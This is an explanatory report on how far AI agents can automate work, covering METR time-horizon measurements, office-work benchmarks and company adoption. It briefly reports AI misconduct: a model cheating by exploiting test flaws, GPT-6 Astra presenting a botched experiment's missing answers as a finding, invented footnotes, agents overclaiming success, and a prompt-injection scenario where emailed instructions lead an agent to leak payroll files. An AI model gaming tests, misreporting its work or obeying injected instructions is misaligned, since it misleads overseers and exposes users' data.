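|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | About 13 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | About 6 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | About 35 minutes |

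So an agent that can finish a week's work half the time might be dependable only on tasks of about half an hour.

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than Ord's formula predicts. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong). The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The gap is wider for Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was a little over an hour in March, while the formula would have given almost four hours.

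Some of this gap comes from METR's curve. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, and a few such failures flatten the whole curve. In a March 2026 note on its methods, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. The recalculated 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% one, much closer to Ord's 0.32.

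The pattern of failures is stronger evidence against a constant failure rate. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six attempts at about a third, failed in all six at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length had the same risk of failure, all six attempts would have the same result on at most about 7% of these tasks, rather than about two-thirds. Success therefore depends much more on the task than on luck.

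A firm that delegates the same kinds of work every month can learn which tasks the agent always completes, and hand those over with more confidence than the agent's overall horizon would justify. Running the agent again will seldom help with a task it always fails. While the firm is learning which tasks are which, it has to check results carefully, because a failure may look like a success.

Ord's model is too pessimistic about long tasks. At four times the horizon, it predicts a 6% success rate, while a curve through GPT-5's two measured points predicts 24%. Agents can do some long tasks that happen to suit them, even though they fail at much shorter ones.

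An agent that succeeds at eight-hour tasks 90% of the time would need a 50% horizon of about 53 hours under Ord's model, or about 119 hours if its success rate fell as gradually with task length as GPT-5's does. If the 50% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach that reliability 10 to 14 months after their 50% horizon reached eight hours. METR has found that 80% horizons grow at a very similar rate to 50% horizons, so reliability is improving too, but with a delay.

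METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a single broken task could change the result. The 35 minutes in the table is therefore only an illustration. With GPT-5's flatter curve, the figure would be less than ten minutes.

### How far to trust the numbers

The most obvious weakness is the shortage of long tasks. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that last eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. According to Cotra's essay, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. That leaves very little data to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the interval for its time horizon stretches from 5.3 to 66 hours.

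The November suite adds the long tasks that were lacking, but its human times are less reliable because most of them are estimates. METR found in a March note that about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the new estimates are no better, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Measuring the times instead would be expensive, because someone would have to pay skilled professionals to spend weeks on each task, and some of them would fail.

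The March note also tested how much the results depend on choices in the analysis. These are its estimates for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out published tasks | Usually changes by 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Usually lower |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range of 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, with a range of 0–50% |

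Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the published tasks, because the model had done very well on a handful of RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those problems, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. But a few tasks can still change a horizon estimate this much.

METR responds to concerns about these choices by saying that reasonable alternatives generally give estimates within its published intervals. It considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often shifting estimates by a factor of two in either direction. This is a fair defence of the intervals, but it also means that people shouldn't quote the central estimate alone, as they usually do. METR (2026) also found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat by exploiting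 flaws in the tests.

The estimated doubling time is more reliable than the estimated horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about how long tasks take humans through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Most such errors raise or lower all the models' horizons together, so they barely affect the growth rate.

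ErnestScribbler acknowledges that the rate could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical professional, which would affect strong models more than weak ones. The analysis also found that counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise horizons by 28–47%, while most of the corrections in METR's own note would lower them.

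Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

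GPT-4 started close to the bottom of this flat stretch, so some of the rapid growth after 2023 was easier than it looked. But that can't explain the growth after early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat stretch with a horizon of about an hour. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which means the horizon doubled roughly every 3.3 months. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time was about five months, still faster than the original trend.

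### Tidy tasks and real ones

The chart's critics also object to what people infer from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart on X, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The tasks are weak evidence for that because each has complete instructions, a clear end and a test that a program can run, while a manager's request often has none of these.

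METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and in its original paper it found that agents did worse on the messier ones. In later research, agents' performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A colleague might still reject code that passes every test, so the automatic score leaves out part of what a firm would spend on checking the work.

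Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and research work inside OpenAI and Google, using data the two companies have published. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on this work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart for matching models were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

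Those ratios are rough. The longer horizons were converted from scores on ECI, a general index of AI capability, rather than measured by METR. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible as assigned. If more than a fifth of tasks are impossible at every length, even the most capable agent has no 80% horizon. But even if these problems inflated the gap tenfold, the horizon on real work would still be less than a third of the extrapolated one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite.

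Agents can also do better than their measured horizon when the specification is unusually good. Cotra points to agents that have written a web browser or a C compiler, work that would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than expected from the models' horizons at the time. A compiler has a precise definition and many test cases, unlike a vague request from a manager.

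METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) tested whether the trend applies outside software, using nine benchmarks in areas such as science, mathematics, robotics, computer use and self-driving. Horizons in other fields were generally growing at rates similar to the original seven-month trend, but from very different levels, though the data for many of the benchmarks are less robust. Agents might therefore be years further behind in one field than in another while improving at a similar rate in both.

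That study dates from July 2025, so it supports the seven-month trend but not the faster one since. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and where a program can easily verify an answer. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such a check. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore may not hold for contract negotiation or market analysis.

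### Tasks that need judgement

METR's tests of AI research include both verifiable tasks and tasks that are harder to verify. One verifiable task is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. An agent can tell whether each change helped by checking whether the training run got faster. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on the speedrun.

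Without such a measure, models have made poorer decisions. When METR gave Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions in the difficult software tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, even though METR had been unable to find the limit of the model's abilities with its software tasks.

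The November update included judgement tasks because METR wants to know whether AI could automate AI research. The question had become more pressing that month, when a heavily redacted METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

In one task, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. No program could grade this work, but METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know what a good one looks like. It has to test something that matters, be possible to run, and give interpretable results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

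The models had still improved. METR rated the best performance from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". That bar is evidently lower than what METR would need for its own research. A firm would have the same problem if an agent wrote a market analysis that was competent for a new analyst but that nobody wanted to act on.

In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already included a dataset of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026). Scoring an argument takes far less time than designing an evaluation, so task length is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Models that can finish a week-long programming task may still judge short arguments poorly.

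Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move toward more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. Neither result shows how fast models are catching up, because there are only a few judgement tasks and a rating such as "borderline" can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR told *MIT Technology Review* that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects their trends to remain difficult to establish. They also take longer to score, since a researcher has to read every proposed evaluation, while a program can score a thousand software runs overnight.

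## How agents perform on real office work

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tested whether six leading models could do its own employees' jobs. None did the work well enough to take it over. Results from other tests of office work range from 2.5% to parity with human experts, largely because the tests measure different things.

### The Epoch Automation Reports

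Epoch's test has 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch scored the results with rubrics listing the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised any of these results if an employee had submitted it.

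The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they are two-thirds of the way to doing the job. For example, they were able to suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments worth running.

GPT-6 Astra made the most worrying mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, where a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. Its write-up would have misled anyone who didn't also check the individual runs.

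Fable 5.1's worst chart had far too much information in it, even though Epoch had given the model many examples of its house style. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple chart. An editor can spot a cluttered graph in seconds, but could check for an hour and still miss an error like Astra's.

An agent's flawed work may still save money, depending on how long it takes to fix. In the earlier delegation example, the task costs $480 if the employee does it by hand. If she briefs the agent, checks its work and spends five hours fixing its errors, the total is $405, including the cost of running the agent, so the firm saves $75. If the errors are so scattered that she has to start again, the total is $585, and the firm loses $105 by using the agent.

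Models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, although open-weight models struggled even with this work. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch removed chart generation from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

Removing that task lowered the average only slightly. If it had stayed in with a score of 100%, and all tasks counted equally, the leaders would have averaged about 68%. But if Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, the average could stay near 65% for years while agents take over more of the work. The number of tasks removed would then be a better measure of progress.

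Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Fable 5.1 had scored 166 a few weeks earlier. This large gain on the index was not enough for a model to meet the employee standard, though it may have brought the models closer.

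The test is small and covers one organisation whose staff do unusually demanding research. It is also harsher than a real job in one respect, because employees get comments on their drafts, and managers don't usually judge them incapable of the job when a first draft needs changes.

### Anson Ho's three tasks

The test grew out of an experiment by Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI. In Epoch's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), Ho tried to hand over three pieces of work to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt. He also forecast when an AI would produce something he would use.

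| Task | Result in February 2026 | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho thought success would be as likely as not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with too many small errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
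| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text moved to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The economic model has more than forty parameters and is hard to solve reliably. Claude Code quickly built a site that looked right, but many of the site's predictions differed greatly from those of the official version.

Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments on its article. Claude added the graphs and links missing from the first draft, but the new draft had new problems, and Ho decided he would rather rewrite the whole article himself. This is the $585 case, in which a person pays for the agent's attempt and then does all the work anyway.

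The third task was the least demanding for a person. It takes Ho about two hours, mostly copying and formatting. Claude's browser extension couldn't copy and paste the whole document. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, moved the main text to the newsletter platform Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the publish button, and a click could have sent the garbled version to more than ten thousand subscribers.

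Ho's third result is probably the most out of date of the three, because agents have become much better at using computers since then. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In another of Epoch's tests, models play the strategy game *Slay the Spire* by clicking on the screen. Mantell and Stewart describe how, within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

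Ho expected that once AI could do all three tasks, he would move on to whatever it still did badly rather than lose his job. For example, if a model could write better questions for Epoch's podcast than the staff can, the hard part would become asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people will expect automation too soon if they reduce a job to a few tasks and predict when AI will do those.

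### Three broader tests

OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's on the same task, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one. At launch, the best model did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By February 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them. Ho pointed out that AI's effects on the economy were still muted, so the test had not worked well as an early sign of automation. Models have improved a great deal since February, and a test on which they had already matched people is of little use for measuring how much further they have to go.

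AI agents do much worse on the Remote Labor Index. Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, built it with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include 3D product animations, music transcription, web video games and the formatting of research papers (The Washington Post, 2026). Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. In the first results, from 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About half of the failures The Daily Beast describes were finished but poor in quality, and systems left roughly a third of the projects incomplete.

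The 2.5% figure describes models more than a year old, though people still quote it as current, including a reader who commented on Hong and colleagues' article in November 2026. Since those models came out, the best time horizon on METR's software tasks has risen from a few hours to about a working week. Agents would almost certainly complete more of the projects now, but progress in programming is a poor guide to how many more, because many of the projects involve animation, sound or design.

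The newest of the three tests is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 1, 2026. It contains 206 tasks from 14 specialised suppliers in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design, biology and software engineering. SemiAnalysis left out fields such as government and real estate, where it thinks few tasks will justify the price of the best models.

When GDPx launched, the top score was 12%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Less than four weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). That is fast progress, but only about six tasks separate the two leaders. Both models lose points because their safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Those refusals matter to a biotechnology company that needs the work done, but anyone measuring the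 models' capability should exclude them.

SemiAnalysis collected very hard tasks so that its test would still separate the best models after several more releases. A score of 19.3% therefore does not mean that agents can do a fifth of professional work.

### Why the scores differ so much

| Test | What the model is given | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | A complete request with its files | Comparisons in which it does at least as well as an expert | Parity by February 2026 |
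| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and files | Projects that a client would accept | 2.5% in 2025 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A new employee's context, to search for itself | Share of an employee's requirements met | 65% in October 2026; no model met the full standard in November |
| GDPx | A specialist's task | Tasks solved, with no partial credit by default in law and finance | 12% at launch, 19.3% in late November 2026 |

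A model that starts with a complete request and the right files can skip some of the hardest parts of office work. Epoch's models had to find what they needed in a workspace and infer the house style from examples. Ho thought Opus 4.5 struggled with his article partly because it knew too little about his preferences. A firm that wrote better instructions might therefore get better results from the same agent, but it would spend more time writing them.

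Partial credit makes an even larger difference. Suppose a task has ten requirements, a client will accept the work only if it meets all ten, and a model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others.

| Average share of requirements met | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

This model would score 65% on a test that gives partial credit, but 1% if only accepted work counted. The true gap is smaller because real requirements aren't independent, and a model that misunderstands a task tends to fail several of them together. The table also suggests why automation could arrive abruptly. Raising the partial-credit score from 65% to 80% gives the client very little finished work, while raising it from 90% to 99% increases acceptance from about a third to nine-tenths. Hong and colleagues expect something like this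 at Epoch, with people handing over each task once a model passes the threshold for it.

Comparisons have a different weakness, which is that the better of two results may still be unusable. For example, a company might order the same 100 market analyses from an agent and a consultant. In 60 cases, both leave out a competitor that the company had to know about, and graders prefer the agent's version because it is better written. In the other 40, the consultant covers everything and wins. The agent also covers everything in ten of those 40, but less clearly. The agent wins 60% of the comparisons, but the company would accept only ten of its analyses, compared with 40 of the consultant's.

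Even tests that ask only for acceptable work can set very different standards. Researchers at MIT took thousands of text-based tasks from official descriptions of US jobs and had people who do those jobs judge whether an AI's answer was "minimally sufficient". By that standard, models in the spring of 2024 succeeded about half the time at tasks that take a person three to four hours, and by the third quarter of 2025 they succeeded about 65% of the time. On METR's software tasks, the best models didn't reach a one-hour horizon until 2025. Passable text is evidently much easier to produce than a working program. The MIT researchers warned that widespread automation "may still be some distance away" in fields with little tolerance for errors, according to Fortune (2026).

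Models also do better on tasks where they can check their own work, but they get no error message when a chart is too crowded or an experiment tests the wrong thing.

Even so, a clear measure of success isn't always enough for an agent to do well. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. They could run experiments to see how much an idea helped, and they used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement in the human paper. An agent can learn from a measurement that an idea has failed, but it still has to think of a better one. The article's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", also warns against relying on an agent's own account of its success.

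### Working with an agent instead

A model that can't yet do a task alone may still save a person a lot of time on it. In a pilot study in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, so it was about 1.8 times as fast.

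The pilot compares two models, so it can't measure how much either one helps compared with having no AI. METR had run trials comparing work with and without AI, but found them increasingly hard to interpret. METR (2026) explained in February that its trials were probably missing the most active AI users, mainly because developers now expected so much help from AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents. Giving everyone an AI and the same task avoids most of these problems.

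Researchers can also ask people how much faster they work. In a July review of the evidence, METR (2026) cited self-reported productivity gains of about two times in its own research and about four times in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Both reports urged great caution about such claims.

Making a script run faster is a checkable task, and the speed-up could be much smaller for designing a research project. But joint work has an advantage on the tasks where delegation fails, because a person can catch a mistake before the agent builds on it. Somebody who glanced at the first results of Astra's experiment would have seen the empty answers and raised the token budget, which would have kept the false finding out of the report. Mollick had a similar experience with the literature course he asked Fable 5.2 to make. He says the model fixed each problem in minutes once he pointed it out.

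This kind of work takes far more of a person's time than successful delegation. The participants with Fable 5 needed 4.4 active hours to match eight hours of work with the older model. In the earlier example, delegating an eight-hour task to an agent with a 90% success rate took 2.3 hours of an employee's time, including occasional rework, and the employee could do something else while the agent ran. The difference is larger for ongoing work. Mollick suspects that he could make a real attempt at the newsletter business Fable 5.2 designed for him if people put in a few hours a week. Three hours a week would be 39 times the 20 minutes a month he had offered.

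## How companies use agents so far

Companies that buy agents mostly use them to get more work out of their existing employees, and many then hire fewer new ones. This finding comes from 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, reported in Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026). Interviewees described few layoffs and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

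The companies range from AI start-ups to law firms, hedge funds, trucking companies and century-old manufacturers. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the researchers chose them for variety and did not try to make the sample representative. Anthropic also sells Claude, and companies that had tried it and given up would not be among the customers available to interview. The study is therefore more useful for showing how adoption happens than how often it succeeds.

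The interviews covered nearly 300 uses of AI. *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that where people described the benefits, 55% of uses had raised the company's output, 19% had cut its costs and 7% had directly benefited employees. About 19% had produced no business value so far. In roughly a quarter of those, checking the AI's work took up the time it saved, according to *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), on the Czech site AI Founders. These findings rely on what interviewees told the researchers, not on experiments. One executive found that employees were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs, so management probably didn't know about some of the savings.

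### Automation from above, experiments from below

Managers often begin by choosing a process and telling someone to automate it. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes one such case at a law firm in Anthropic's study of 58 companies. A developer had automated the firm's mailroom, so the firm asked for a system to check for conflicts of interest, which arise when a new client's interests clash with those of an existing one. In less than a week, the developer built an agent that took a lawyer's request in plain language and called up the right software to run the check. But the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the conflict-checking staff. The staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and went back to the old process.

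Employees also build tools that nobody asked for. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' contributions to 401(k) plans, a type of US workplace pension, reach the right investment funds. Doing this by hand took 80 hours because someone had to compare records from dozens of systems and providers. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the company still needed an outside contractor to build a proper version, and months later the tool was still not in use. At $60 an hour, the rate in the earlier delegation example, each manual check costs $4,800.

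The delay is frustrating but may be reasonable, because somebody has to maintain an in-house program after its author moves on. The operations director of a large law firm dropped a plan to build a recruitment dashboard with AI because maintaining it would have cost much more than a ready-made one, which was $30 to $100 a month.

The uses interviewees valued most tended to change people's jobs. At a construction company, project managers used to phone every building site each morning for progress reports and write them up for clients. An agent now does this, and the managers use the time to talk to clients about more important problems. Other companies have merged jobs, for example by making one person responsible for a customer from the first sales contact onwards.

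This pattern doesn't prove that reorganising creates the value, because companies probably redesign jobs only for uses they already expect to pay off. Reorganising could still plausibly create value by reducing delays between tasks. An employee with an assistant may finish a report in half the time, but if the report then waits a week for approval, the client gets it hardly any sooner. Only someone with authority over the whole process can shorten the wait. Most companies have not made such deep changes. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* cites a Deloitte finding that 34% of enterprises use AI to deeply transform their core processes and products.

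### Using AI and delegating to it

Official surveys count any use of AI, so a company that drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that uses an agent to process its invoices. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, based on the US Census Bureau's regular business survey, that 18% of firms used AI in some business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms are more likely to use it.

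The share of US firms using AI had reached just over 21% by the second quarter of 2026, according to a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed. If the share rose three percentage points every six months, half of US firms would be using AI by early 2031. Adoption usually speeds up after a slow start, so this date is a benchmark rather than a forecast. But managers weren't expecting a jump. Between December and May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to use AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Comparisons with earlier years can mislead, because in November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about AI used in any business function, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

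Surveys of individuals give higher figures than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people used generative AI for work in November 2025. Both results can be right, because most firms are small but many people work for large ones, and because an employee can use a chatbot without the knowledge of whoever fills in the firm's survey.

The available figures on delegation come from companies that sell AI agents. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, and 16% used them for cross-team or end-to-end processes.

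| Who uses AI | For what | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, around the end of 2025 | Any business function | 18% |
| US firms, second quarter of 2026 | Any business function | Just over 21% |
| Individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | About 41% |
| Organisations in Anthropic's survey | Agents for multi-stage work | 57% |
| Organisations in Anthropic's survey | Agents for cross-team or end-to-end processes | 16% |

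The organisations in Anthropic's survey are clearly not typical, since the share using agents for multi-stage work was larger than the share of US firms using any AI. If 16% of the US firms that use AI had also reached the last row of the table, they would make up only about 3% of all US firms. The true share could be lower, because Anthropic surveyed keen adopters, or higher by now, because agents have improved.

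In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rated how much autonomy people gave Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. People gave it more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The difference was clearest for blog posts, which took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the median chat or Cowork conversation but a single human prompt in the median Claude Code session. Part of the gap remained when the products ran on the same model, so the product itself seems to affect how much people delegate.

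Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the planning decisions, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. These users are delegating tasks, mostly in programming, rather than whole jobs.

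### Fewer vacancies, few layoffs

Two-thirds of the companies in *Working with AI* said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described anyone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that most of those hiring less expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third left posts empty when people resigned. Ten companies hired more people because of AI, mainly to introduce the tools.

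A company can shrink considerably without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. If 12% of a 1,000-person workforce leaves each year, the company will have 100 fewer employees after ten months. Contractors are even easier to cut. Nine companies in the study reduced outsourcing, and one financial firm dropped more than 100 offshore data and software contractors, whose lost jobs would not appear in a survey of US employment.

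Young people would notice a hiring slowdown first. Neely cites Stanford researchers who found that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI has lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers leave open how much of this gap AI caused. Interest rates and earlier over-hiring could also have reduced junior recruitment in fields such as software, and these causes are hard to separate when they affect the same occupations.

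Goldman Sachs tracks how many layoffs companies attribute to AI. US employers normally lay off or discharge well over a million people a month for any reason.

The count is weak evidence because it relies on the reasons companies choose to give, so it may overstate or understate AI's effect on jobs. A chief executive who hired too many people or lost customers may prefer to attribute job cuts to AI, because that sounds like progress to investors. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of upsetting staff. A company might also cut jobs to pay for AI that doesn't yet do the work of the people who left. Companies don't usually announce vacancies they decided not to advertise, so the count leaves out the main effect that Anthropic's customers described.

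The evidence on productivity is also weak. Interviewees credited AI with large gains, and six start-ups estimated that they would need, on average, four times as many staff without it. But none of them could observe how the same company would do without AI, and founders of AI start-ups are hardly neutral. METR has had difficulty finding developers willing to work without AI, which suggests that better estimates will be hard to get.

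### What slows companies down

The most common obstacle in the interviews was having too much AI output to review, with 49 mentions in the tally that AI Founders reproduces. Staff resistance had 43 mentions, the need for expert checking and testing 42, sceptical customers 13 and regulation four. The count for regulation may understate how often it is an obstacle, since the sample didn't include companies that regulation kept from using Claude.

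Agents also need access to company data, which is often scattered across old systems, as in the 401(k) case. Some companies in the study are building shared data warehouses and secure places to run in-house software, so that sales and operations staff can use AI to query business records. Each new permission adds a security risk. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may follow them. If the agent can also open the payroll files, the attacker may get those files. A cautious company will therefore grant access slowly, and the agent can't do much until it has that access.

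Much of what an agent needs to know isn't recorded in any company system, so companies usually have to ask their experts, who have the most to lose, to write the instructions and judge the results. One employee compared helping with such a project to building your own coffin. At a law firm, two partners asked an assistant how he got AI to draft better letters than his colleagues did, but he didn't want to share his method. Better models may infer more from examples, but they can't learn from work that people don't share.

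Responsibility for errors is a problem inside companies as well as in court. In September Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, complained that unreviewed AI output was landing on co-workers (Southern, 2026, *Shopify CEO Warns AI 'Slop Grenades' Shift Work To Coworkers*). One company in Anthropic's study had the same problem with enthusiasts who sent its IT team seven pages of AI-written instructions. In terms of the delegation condition, the sender saves the time the task would have taken while a colleague has to check the result, so the sender delegates too much. At Anthropic, whose staff use agents far more than most, even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*).

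Finally, companies have built their processes around what people can do and will agree to do. One business in the study introduced an agent that checks applications against company policy before a human reviewer decides. Management wanted to double the number of cases each reviewer handled and cut the following year's planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. Some reviewers could now finish a case in two minutes, but others still took more than ten. Reviewers had no reason to do twice the work for the same pay, so management considered offering them gift cards.

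### Whether the change will take decades

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think obstacles like these will spread the effects of AI over decades. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's presentation of their joint work, divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with law firms. Creating a new language model is invention, and building it into a better product for legal research is innovation. Diffusion happens only when law firms in general start to use that product. Invention can be fast without speeding up diffusion, which depends on how quickly people and organisations change their habits, rules and contracts.

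Electricity is the usual precedent for slow gains from a new technology. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but electricity did little to raise productivity in US factories for nearly 40 years. Many owners had replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else in the building. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

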